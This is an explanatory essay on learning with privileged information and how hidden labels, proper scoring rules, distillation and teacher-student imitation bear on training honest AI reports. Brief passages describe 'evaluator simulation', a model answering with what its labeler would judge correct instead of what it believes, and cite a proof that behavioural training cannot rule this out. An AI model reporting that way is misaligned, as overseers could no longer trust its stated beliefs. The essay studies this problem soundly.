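# Learning with privileged information as a way to train honest AI reports

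## Labels made with information the model never sees

In learning with privileged information, whoever produces the training signal for a machine-learning model has information that the model never receives as input. This information can be a later event, the full state of a simulator, a worked solution, or a list of the behaviours that developers planted in the model. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, trace the theory to a 2009 paper by Vapnik and Vashist, who wanted classifiers to learn from fewer examples. Researchers have since applied it to robots, forecasting systems and language models.

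This arrangement could also help train an AI system to report what it believes, including its doubts. The model can't copy information it never sees, so it has to estimate it, and under the right kind of reward an honest estimate scores best.

### A biopsy behind the label

Suppose a model reads a patient's symptoms, such as a cough and weight loss, and answers whether the patient has cancer. Weeks later, a surgeon takes a biopsy and a pathologist examines the tissue. The finding becomes the training label, 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and a training program adjusts the model so that its answers get closer to the labels. Whatever produces the label is called the *labeler*. Here it is the pathologist, but it can also be a program, another model or a later event. The *privileged information* is what the labeler has and the model lacks, which in this case is the tissue.

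British family doctors already use models much like this one. In *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025) fitted logistic regressions (equations that turn a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability) to the records of 7.46 million adults in England, 129,715 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The equations use inputs including age, smoking, family history and symptoms to estimate the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer. Among 2.64 million other patients in England, the estimates were well *calibrated*, meaning that they closely matched the share of patients who had cancer. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the same equations overestimated the risk. Recorded cancer was rarer there, at about 1.2% of patients against 1.7% in England, and a model fitted to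 one population does not adjust its probabilities when it is used in another.

Vapnik used the term a little more narrowly. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe the training data as triplets of an input x, additional information x\*, and a label y. In one of their examples, x is what doctors know before an operation, y is the outcome three weeks later, and x\* is what happened in between, such as complications during surgery. In another, x is the history of an exchange rate up to a given moment and x\* is its course afterwards. Once trained, the model must predict y from x alone. In these examples, x\* is supplied during training in addition to the label, whereas in the symptom case the hidden information reaches the model only through the label. The wider sense of the term, anything the labeler has and the model lacks, covers both.

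### Belief, honesty and truth

A label can mark an answer as right or wrong, but a wrong answer may still be an honest one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give formal definitions that keep the two apart. They distinguish the true structure of the environment from the model's own picture of it, which may be mistaken. The model's *belief* in a statement is the probability that its own picture gives to the statement, in view of what the model has observed. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts. An answer y to a question about some variable Y is *honest* if no alternative ŷ is more probable on the model's own picture:

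Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible ŷ.

Their illustration is a football referee who must rule on offside from the linesmen's reports. In one version, the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee trusts them, but this time they are wrong. The call is honest but false, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better. In another version, the linesmen are always right, but the referee wrongly believes that someone bribed them and disallows a good goal. This call is also honest, but it is false because of the referee's own mistaken belief.

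Training on true labels can correct only one of the two errors. Enough reviewed matches would teach the suspicious referee that these linesmen are reliable. The trusting referee would still miss the one report in a hundred that is wrong, because nothing visible at the moment of the call distinguishes it from the others. Similarly, labels can correct how a model interprets a symptom such as a cough, but they don't give it information about the tissue when it makes a diagnosis.

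Friedl and colleagues treat a question as a request for the single best guess, but they note other readings, such as a request for the model's probability. An *honest report* therefore gives either the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability or that probability itself.

How much "belief" means depends on the system. A logistic regression has no internal estimate that could differ from the probability it states. The question of honesty arises with systems such as language models, which may represent one thing internally and write another. Philosophers dispute whether such systems have beliefs at all, but the formal definition requires only a representation of the world that yields probabilities.

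*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) offers a rival definition of honesty. It argues that an act is honest to the degree that it is suited to building or maintaining trust, and that honesty is neither truthfulness nor sincerity. Someone can then be honest by keeping a promise, or dishonest by cheating at a game, without stating anything, and the same act can be honest towards one person and dishonest towards another. This definition may be closer to how people use the word, but it is much harder to turn into a training label, and the mathematics of hidden labels applies to the narrower definition.

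### Why a hidden label rewards the model's own probability

Let p be the probability of cancer given the symptoms, and let q be the probability that the model states. *Squared loss* charges the model (y − q)², where y is the label. With probability p the label is 1 and the charge is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p the label is 0 and the charge is q². The average charge is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

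The term p(1 − p) is the expected loss from not having seen the biopsy, and it is the same whatever probability q the model gives. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving p.

*Log loss*, the usual choice for training language models, gives the same result. The loss is −ln q when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − q) when it is 0. The slope of the average loss is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

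Take ten patients with identical symptoms, seven of whom have cancer. A model that states 0.7 for each pays 0.09 seven times and 0.49 three times under squared loss, an average of 0.21. If it hedges at 0.5 it pays 0.25 every time. If it states 1.0 it pays nothing for the seven and a full 1 for each of the other three, an average of 0.30. Here are the same three statements under squared loss, log loss and the plain distance between statement and label:

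| Stated probability | Squared loss | Log loss | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Unlike squared distance, a penalty equal to the absolute distance between the stated probability and the label rewards the model for overstating its confidence. If the model believes a claim is true with probability 0.7, it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 1.

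A *proper scoring rule* is a reward or penalty without that defect. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents it as a game against Nature. A player quotes a probability distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if the player's expected penalty is lowest when they quote the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other distribution gives a higher expected penalty. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) explains that squared loss and log loss are both strictly proper. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the classical rules assume the forecaster maximises expected reward and holds a belief that a single probability distribution can express.

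The argument relies on two readings of p. The first is the model's own probability that the patient has cancer, and stating it maximizes the score the model can expect given its own beliefs. The second is the frequency of cancer among patients who look alike to the model, which is the number training pushes the statement towards. Once training has made the model's probabilities match the data, the two readings coincide, and stating the label's probability is the same as stating a belief.

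It matters that the model never sees the biopsy result. If it leaked into the input, p would be 0 or 1 for every patient, and the model would do best by copying the result.

The report described so far is the best possible one, and real training can fail to produce it. Gustavell, Sissala and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting lung cancer stage at diagnosis based on self-reported symptoms*, trained models on questionnaires from 486 patients whom doctors in Stockholm had referred for suspected lung cancer, using diagnoses from later medical records as labels. All three algorithms they used gave poorly calibrated probabilities for non-advanced cancers, and one also did for advanced cancers. The researchers suspect that they had too few patients for such faint signals.

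Results are better with more data. Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, trained neural networks on ultrasound images from 3,652 patients, mostly with labels from tissue that pathologists examined after surgery. The predicted risk corresponded well to the observed share of malignant tumours, even at hospitals whose images the networks had not trained on. This is encouraging for hidden labels, but it is not a clean test of the derivation. The team used focal loss, a variant of log loss whose minimum is not in general at the true probability, and they credit the calibration partly to that choice and partly to the network's design.

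### When the label is somebody's opinion

According to the derivation, the model will report the probability *of the label*. That equals the probability of cancer only if the label is correct, and a biopsy result is a pathologist's judgement, which can be wrong.

Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, measured how often pathologists disagree. Eight expert pathologists independently classified 792 skin lesions that doctors suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. In 14.9% of cases, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's, which would ordinarily have served as the label. Agreement was lowest for melanomas that had not yet become invasive, with the panel unanimous on 10 of 73.

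In 72 cases, fewer than five experts agreed on a diagnosis, so the most experienced pathologist decided the label. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than anyone else on the panel. A model trained on these labels would score best by learning this pathologist's tendencies as well as how to diagnose the disease.

How much this harms honesty depends on the kind of mistake. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones, which a model can learn. In the example of the ten patients, a pathologist who misses one cancer in ten at random lowers the best-scoring statement from 0.7 to 0.63, which is inaccurate but still makes cancer the best guess. But if this pattern of symptoms goes with a tumour that is hard to see under the microscope, and the pathologist finds only four of the seven cancers,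 the best-scoring statement falls to 0.4 and the best guess becomes no cancer. A model that still puts the chance of cancer at 0.7 would score worse by saying so than by *evaluator simulation*, which means answering with what the labeler would judge correct instead of what the model believes.

### When the answer has no room for doubt

The other assumption is that the model can express doubt in its answer. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's equations output a probability, which doctors need because national guidance in Britain recommends further investigation when the chance of cancer passes a threshold, such as 3%. For a patient with a 4% chance, the best guess is "no cancer". That answer is honest by the formal definition, but a doctor who received only that answer would send home a patient who should have tests.

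Rewards for correct answers generally give no incentive to report uncertainty. Friedl and colleagues imagine that an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is to call whatever seems most likely, so the reward does favour honesty in their sense. But the best call is the same whether the referee's belief in it is 0.51 or 0.99. If the referee may also say "I don't know" for no reward, doing so is never better than guessing. The reward also does nothing to discourage a confident tone.

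One remedy is to ask the model to state its doubt separately from its answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines honesty for language models as stating, before answering, a confidence that matches the chance of answering correctly. A model that reports 80% should be right 80% of the time. The target for each question is the share of sampled answers that are correct, which the model does not see when it states its confidence.

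The form of the answer depends partly on the training method. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a language model to reproduce example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own attempts and makes those that earned a high reward more likely. *Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. In Robert and Qader's example, the teacher's prompt contains the question "What is 3 × 4?" and the answer.

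Fine-tuning on the words "yes" and "no" uses log loss, so the probability the model gives internally to "yes" should approach 0.7 for the ten patients, but the reader sees only the one word. The results of reinforcement learning, good or bad, depend on the reward the developers choose. Distillation can convey uncertainty directly because the label can itself be a probability. The running example in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) is a teacher that learns from an oncologist's written report and a student that has only the biopsy image. Suppose the teacher gives 0.9 to three quarters of the patients who look alike to the student, and 0.1 to the rest. Under squared or log loss, the student does best by stating the average, 0.7, which is right if the teacher's probabilities are right.

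### Who knows more

In the biopsy case, the labeler knows more than the model about what is being labeled. So does a referee with a video review, or a forecaster once the outcome is known. Developers can sometimes give the labeler this advantage by finding a better instrument or by waiting. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues use the episode to show how a hidden fact can become observable, though they doubt that every fact of interest ever will.

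In the reverse situation, the model can infer more than the labeler, and this can happen even when both have the same data. For example, an autonomous drone may stream its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator who can't interpret the laser points, while the drone's software infers the shapes of objects from them quite well.

A single training run can also lead from one situation to the other. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer's verdicts as labels. The engineer is always right about ordinary code, but the model is later given code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. A model that predicts correctness and one that predicts the engineer's verdicts would fit the training labels equally well, and they prove that no training based on behaviour alone can guarantee the honest one.

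## Classifiers trained with extra descriptions

People learn to recognize things from far fewer examples than machines need. Vapnik thought this was partly because teachers explain and compare as well as marking answers right or wrong. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, therefore added a description x\* to each training input x and its label y. The finished classifier never receives x\*. Researchers still dispute whether the descriptions help. The dispute matters for honest reports too, because a teacher's extra knowledge can improve a student's estimates only if the student learns some of it.

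### How SVM+ uses a description

A *support vector machine* (SVM) classifies by drawing a boundary. It computes a score w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b come from training, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training aims for a wide empty margin on both sides of the boundary, so it asks for a score of at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one. Real data rarely allow this. The amount by which example i falls short is its *slack*, ξᵢ. A positive example with a score of 0.4 has a slack of 0.6, and one with a score of −0.5, on the wrong side of the boundary, has a slack of 1.5. The ordinary SVM minimizes

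½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin and the constant C sets the price of slack.

Vapnik and Vashist's algorithm, SVM+, computes each slack from the description: ξᵢ = w\*·x\*ᵢ + b\*. In the notation of Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, training minimizes

½(‖w‖² + γ‖w\*‖²) + C Σ (w\*·x\*ᵢ + b\*)

under two constraints on every example:

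yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w\*·x\*ᵢ + b\*) and w\*·x\*ᵢ + b\* ≥ 0.

The ‖w‖² term keeps the margin wide, as before. The γ‖w\*‖² term keeps the slack function simple, so that training can't set each example's slack freely. The sum penalizes the total slack. The first constraint requires each example to meet the margin minus the slack predicted from its description, and the second rules out negative slack.

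After training, the classifier's answer is the sign of w·x + b. This formula doesn't include x\* or w\*, so the description can only affect which w the training produces. Lapin and colleagues proved that an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each training example gets a suitable weight. They also constructed a weighted solution that SVM+ could not reach with any description, so the reverse is false. In effect, the description determines how much each example counts. The equivalent weights emphasize hard examples rather than reducing their influence.

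This training doesn't reward the classifier for pretending to know the description or for stating a probability. Suppose an ordinary SVM gives the same score s, between −1 and 1, to all ten patients who look alike, seven of whom have cancer. Their total slack is 7(1 − s) + 3(1 + s) = 10 − 4s, which is smallest at s = 1. The best score would still be 1 if six or nine of the ten had cancer, so the score is an honest best guess but doesn't show how uncertain that guess is.

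### Poems about handwritten digits

The best-known test of SVM+ used 50 fives and 50 eights from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Feyereisl and Aickelin (2012) describe the data in detail in *Privileged Information for Data Clustering*. The experimenters shrank each image from 28×28 pixels to 10×10 to make the task harder. Each digit also had a poetic description. One begins "A two-part contradictory creature" and later mentions a man throwing a stick and a wriggling snake. The experimenters picked out recurring keywords and scored every digit on 21 of them. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, lists some of the scales, including two-part-ness from 0 to 5 and aggressiveness from 0 to 2. The 100 pixels were x and the 21 scores were x\*.

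Feyereisl and Aickelin report that SVM+ trained with the small images and poetic descriptions did about as well as a classifier trained on the full-size images. They also report that these descriptions were more useful as privileged information than the full-size images.

This result is striking, but the experiment was very small, and whoever described a digit could see whether it was a five or an eight. A second set of descriptions rated the digits on opposites such as masculine and feminine. When Feyereisl and Aickelin ran a standard clustering algorithm on those scores, without labels, it separated the fives from the eights perfectly. The poetic scores alone gave at most 38% agreement with the true classes. A description that merely repeats the label would be useless to SVM+, which already has the label and needs information about which fives are hard to classify.

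Vapnik's slides, *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, report more substantial results on proteins. The task was to distinguish two protein families by their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as x\*. Across 77 pairs of families, SVM+ did no better than an ordinary SVM on 11 and cut the error at least fivefold on 9. For one pair the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%. For another it stayed at 36.2%, although a classifier given the structures made no errors on either pair.

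Vapnik credits the improvement to both the structures and the new algorithm, but the comparison does not separate their effects. SVM+ has four settings to tune where the ordinary SVM has two, as Gavrilov points out, so some of the gain could come from the extra flexibility. On the digits, Lapin and colleagues did better than SVM+ without any descriptions, by learning the weights of the training examples from a large validation set. That is a lot of extra data when the purpose is to save data, but it shows that the gain was possible without the poems.

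### Why 320 examples might do the work of 100,000

The theoretical case for descriptions starts from a known difference in how fast classifiers learn. If some boundary separates the training data without errors, the guaranteed error on new cases falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Otherwise, the guaranteed excess over the training error falls only as 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that the same guarantee takes 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

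They suggest that the gap comes from the number of unknowns. With separable data, training estimates only w. With inseparable data, it also estimates one slack per example, so there are always more unknowns than examples. If an oracle supplied every example's slack relative to the best possible boundary, only w would be left to estimate, and the fast rate would return.

No real teacher knows the slacks. A teacher can at best supply descriptions from which a simple function f\* could predict them. The guarantee then becomes, up to logarithmic factors and with probability 1 − η,

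error ≤ P(f\* ≥ 0) + O((h + h\* − ln η)/n).

Here h and h\* are the VC dimensions of the family of boundaries and the family of slack functions. The *VC dimension* measures a family's capacity as the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. The last term shrinks as 1/n. But P(f\* ≥ 0), the probability that the learned function predicts slack for a new case, must also approach its best value, and in standard situations it does so at the slow rate of √(h\*/n). Vapnik and Izmailov note that special descriptions can make it faster, and they guess that a really intelligent teacher can find them. The reduction from 100,000 examples to 320 is therefore proved for the oracle but only hoped for with other teachers.

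*On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) extended the approach beyond SVMs, but its guarantees relied on the claim that the capacity of the combined problem is exactly h + h\*. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) disproved this claim by constructing two families of capacity d whose combination has capacity 3d. They also studied a setting where the description determines which training examples to ignore, for instance because an unreliable annotator labeled them. They found that using descriptions in this setting can improve on the standard guarantee only if h\* is at most about 2.25 times h.

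The extra information also has to be simple, which excludes many of the most natural uses, such as high-resolution scans that accompany low-resolution photographs. The result concerns worst-case guarantees for one method that counts errors, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that rich descriptions might still make training computationally easier. But the result removes the general reason to expect that a teacher who knows more will speed up learning.

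### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Another way to use x\* is to have the student estimate it. In the method Vapnik and Izmailov call knowledge transfer, a classifier first learns to label examples from their descriptions. The student then learns to predict the useful fragments of each description from x and classifies with those predictions. It learns each fragment's expected value given x, which is an estimate of the kind of hidden information an honest report needs. However, Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that predicting an oncologist's report from a biopsy image is probably harder than deciding whether the image shows cancer.

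Their alternative, *generalized distillation*, passes on the teacher's conclusions instead. First, a teacher model learns to predict y from x\* alone. Next, the teacher assigns every training example a *soft label*, a probability for each class, after dividing its internal scores by a number T called the *temperature*. With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds by their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Finally, the student learns from x, with a loss that mixes the true (hard) label y and the soft label s:

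(1 − λ) × log loss against y + λ × log loss against s.

The log loss against a soft label s is −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q), where q is the probability the student outputs. Self-distillation of language models descends from this scheme.

Suppose a patient has cancer, so y = 1, the softened label is 0.75, and λ is 0.5. The loss for three possible statements is:

| Student states | Loss against hard label | Loss against soft label | Mixed loss |
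|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.58 |

The mixed loss is lowest at 0.875, halfway between the two labels. The hard label alone would push the student towards 1.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that soft labels should speed up learning because each contains more information than a yes-or-no label. But their proof assumes that the student learns at a faster rate, and they say only that they believe this is generally true.

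### Do the gains come from the descriptions?

In one of their simulations, the student saw 50 numbers per example, and the labels contained some random errors. The teacher saw each example's exact distance from the true boundary between the classes. With 200 training examples, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 88% to 95%. In another simulation, the same three of the 50 numbers mattered in every example, and the teacher saw only those three. The student's accuracy rose from 89% to 97%. When the three relevant numbers differed between examples, the teacher scored 96%, but the student stayed close to chance, at 55% without the teacher and 56% with it.

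Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran several of these experiments and concluded that there is no solid evidence that the method works in realistic settings. In the first simulation, the method's advantage shrank to one percentage point at 1,000 examples and disappeared at 2,000. In another experiment, the teacher saw full-size images of digits and the student saw shrunken ones. The original training had stopped after 50 passes through the data, and a student without a teacher caught up when trained for longer.

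In an experiment with a robot arm, the original code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so a high temperature pushed them all towards zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero, they got the best student of all. They also tested TRAM, a neural network that receives privileged information during one stage of training, and it performed just as well when they replaced that information with zeros.

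They then compared methods on four real datasets. The first two rows below give a ranking score on which chance is 0 and perfection is 100, and the other two give accuracy in percent:

| Task | No privileged information | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

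The teacher's extra information was valuable in every case, and none of its advantage reached the student.

The result with zeros is hard to rebut, because an improvement that remains without the privileged information did not come from it. The shrinking advantage is weaker evidence, because the original claim was that privileged information speeds up learning, and a faster learner's lead should disappear once all the models have enough data. In the first simulation, 200 examples with a teacher worked about as well as 2,000 without one, but only when the description was almost ideal. The real datasets were large (about 90,000 asteroids, 260,000 survey responses and 900,000 medical histories), so they provide little evidence about problems where data are scarce. Provodin and colleagues accept that privileged information helps in small, highly stylized problems. Their results don't explain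 away the protein experiments, but those experiments still lack a control with meaningless descriptions.

### Whose doubt a soft label carries

In the earlier example, the teacher correctly gives a 0.9 probability of cancer to three quarters of the patients who look alike to the student and 0.1 to the rest, so the student does best by stating the average, 0.7. A temperature of 2 changes the teacher's labels to 0.75 and 0.25, which lowers their average to 0.625. If these labels are mixed equally with the hard labels, the student does best by stating 0.66. It would then understate the risk of cancer even though all the teacher's original probabilities were right. A temperature of 1 avoids this distortion.

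Even an undistorted soft label reflects only the teacher's uncertainty. A label of 0.9 means that some uncertainty remains even with the oncologist's report. The student sees only the image, so its uncertainty depends on how the labels vary among similar images. It needs many similar images to learn that variation. With few examples, a flexible student can use irrelevant pixels to fit 0.9 to one image and 0.1 to another, reproducing the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it.

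How much the teacher's uncertainty differs from the student's depends on what the student could learn from its inputs. In the simulation with random label errors, the teacher's distance from the boundary was a function of the student's 50 numbers, so a student that learned this function would be exactly as uncertain as the teacher. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the teacher received clean measurements and the student received the same measurements with random noise added. The teacher reached 90% accuracy, while distillation raised the student's accuracy only from 68% to 70%, which was not a significant change. The noise did not affect the teacher's probabilities, so a soft label could be close to certain even when the student's measurements gave it little information about the case. The teacher can also be less certain than the student, because it never sees x in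 this scheme and may be unsure about something that is plain from the student's image.

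## Driving and walking machines that copy a better-informed teacher

A driving simulator records the exact position of every car and pedestrian, including those hidden from the vehicle's cameras. Robotics researchers often use this record to train a teacher, then train a student to copy the teacher's actions using camera images or other ordinary sensor data. This works well when the student can infer the teacher's extra information from its own data. When it can't, the student copies decisions without the information that justified them.

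### Learning by Cheating

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a car to drive through towns in the open-source simulator CARLA. They argued that driving from images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act, and that a developer can solve them one at a time.

In the first stage, a "privileged agent" learned to drive using a bird's-eye map of the road, lane boundaries, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, along with the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It output waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, and a simple controller converted these into steering, throttle and braking. The agent trained on four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot, minimizing the absolute distance between its waypoints and the autopilot's actual path.

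In the second stage, the privileged agent became the teacher of a student with a single forward-facing camera. The student minimized the average of

‖student's waypoints(image, speed) − teacher's waypoints(map, speed)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is again absolute distance. It trained first on the recorded drives. Then it drove the car itself while the teacher supplied the correct waypoints for every situation the student got into, a procedure called *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). A student that sees only good driving never learns to recover from its own mistakes. The teacher could also give waypoints for all four possible commands at once, including turns that the car did not take.

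Chen and colleagues tested these ingredients separately, in a town and weather that were absent from the training data:

| Training of the camera agent | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copies the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copies the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Copies the teacher on its own drives | 64% |
| Copies the teacher on recorded drives, for all commands | 96% |
| Copies the teacher on its own drives, for all commands | 100% |

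Adding a better-informed teacher helped only when the teacher was queried about situations and commands missing from the recordings. The map made it easy to train a teacher that could answer those queries.

The finished student completed every route of the original CARLA benchmark in the unfamiliar town and weather, where the best earlier systems had completed between 90% and 98%, depending on the task. That benchmark ignored collisions. On NoCrash, which counts them, the student completed 85% of routes in dense traffic, against 67% for the best earlier system. After an update to the simulator's graphics and pedestrians, the student completed only 39%. The teacher completed only 45% under the same conditions despite its exact map, so poor vision explains little of the student's failure in dense traffic. On empty streets, however, the teacher completed every route and the student only 70%.

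The method is still in common use. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) cites VIRAL, a system that uses it to train humanoid robots to act from colour cameras by copying a teacher with access to the full simulator state. In driving, students have improved a lot but still perform worse than their teachers. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this gap to what the teachers see. A standard CARLA teacher brakes for pedestrians hidden from the student's camera. It also leaves very small safety margins because it knows the exact speed of every other vehicle.

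Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the teacher to ignore road users outside the camera's view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic. The same student, trained on the same amount of data, then improved from 22.5 to 34.1 points out of 100 on a benchmark of two-kilometre routes. The teacher's score stayed at 73. The information it gave up had not improved its score, and relying on that information had made its driving harder to copy.

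With further changes to its sensors and design, their best student scored 95 on a benchmark of short routes, close to the teacher's 97. But it finished only 87% of those routes without an infraction, compared with 97% for the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to training by copying, because small errors accumulate and the student has not learned how to return to the route.

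### Estimating what the teacher was told

A legged robot can sense its feet slipping, even though it can't see friction. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) to train a four-legged robot to walk on unfamiliar ground. In simulation, they first trained a walking controller by reinforcement learning, giving it access to 17 hidden numbers, including friction, the weight of the load and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers, z, that summarized how the robot should adjust its gait.

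A second network, the adaptation module, then learned to estimate z from the robot's last half second of movements and commands. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on concrete. The loss was ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. As with squared loss on a biopsy label, the module minimizes this loss by predicting the expected value of z given those movements and commands. Kumar and colleagues trained the module on walks in which the controller used its imperfect estimates, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues let their student drive.

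In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimates, 76.2% with the true values, and 52.1% without the adaptation module. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%, although it had not trained on stairs.

Estimating the summary worked better than estimating the full hidden state. A version that directly predicted friction, load and the other hidden variables succeeded in only 56.5% of trials. Chen and colleagues had a similar result when they trained one network to draw the teacher's map from the camera image and another to drive by that map. The pair completed 62% of the routes, while the copying student completed all of them.

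### A prize behind one of two doors

Some hidden facts can be learned only by checking. Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and opening the wrong door loses 10. Looking behind the doors first costs 1. A teacher that can see through the doors never needs to look first, so it always earns 10. The student sees two identical doors. The teacher opens the left door in half of the training examples and the right door in the other half, so the student learns to open each with probability 0.5. It earns 0 on average, whereas it would earn 9 by looking first.

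Training makes the student less likely to look. Under log loss, a student that opens each door half the time has an average loss of 0.69, while one that looks with probability 0.9 and opens each door with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. DAgger doesn't fix this, because whenever the student has not yet looked, the teacher's action is to open a door.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result. Let S be the full state, f(S) the part of it that the student observes, and π(S) the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. The student that copies best under log loss follows

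π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o].

Whenever the student observes o, it takes the average of the teacher's actions over all the states that would look like o. The *imitation gap* is the student's loss from copying actions that only make sense with the teacher's extra information.

In one of their tasks, the agent can earn 1 by opening the first door, which requires a code it must discover by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, earns 2, and the rest lose 2. The teacher sees which door earns 2 and opens it. The student can't see this, so with four doors, a student that copies the teacher perfectly picks among the other three at random and loses 0.67 on average, although it could have earned 1 from the first door. In the experiment, the best method based purely on imitation averaged −0.59.

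A student that copies its teacher's actions also doesn't learn how much each choice is worth. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a version of the two-door problem in which looking is impossible, the correct door earns 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and a wrong door earns nothing. The copying student still opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average. It would average 1 by always opening the left door, but it can't tell from the teacher's actions that the left door is worth more.

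The kind of average the student learns depends on the loss. Suppose that in ten identical camera images a driving teacher puts the next waypoint 10 metres ahead seven times and at 0 metres three times, stopping for a pedestrian the camera can't see. Under squared loss, the student does best by predicting the mean, 7 metres, so it slows down. Under the absolute distance that Chen and colleagues used, it does best by predicting the median, 10 metres, so it drives on at full speed. Absolute loss has the same defect in forecasting, where a forecaster does best by rounding a probability of 0.7 up to 1.

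### Repairs to the student and to the teacher

Weihs and colleagues' repair, ADVISOR, lets the student copy when copying is possible and learn from reward when it isn't. An auxiliary network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. If d is the distance between its prediction and what the teacher does, the student's loss is

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss, with w = e^(−αd).

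The constant α sets how quickly the student stops copying. In the two-door example, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for each door. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), it equals ln 2, so w is 2^(−α). When α is 4, w is 1/16, and the student learns almost entirely from the reward.

In the task with the code, methods based on ADVISOR earned the full score of 1, while reinforcement learning alone earned 0. In simulated homes, ADVISOR reached a given position in 88% of attempts, against 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning. But it found a named type of object in only 30% of attempts, against 32% for reinforcement learning alone. Li and colleagues point out that ADVISOR reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning when the teacher can't be copied, which wastes the considerable resources spent on the teacher.

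They change the teacher instead. Their method trains the teacher by reinforcement learning with the full state, trains the student to copy it, and then resets the teacher to the student's behaviour before the next round. In the two-door example, the teacher's updates favour the left door when the prize is on the left and the right door when it is on the right, and these updates cancel when the student averages them. Once the student has learned to open the door where it saw the prize, looking is worth 9 in both cases, so the updates that favour looking do not cancel. The method reached the best possible result on both of Li and colleagues' door problems, even when the student learned only by copying.

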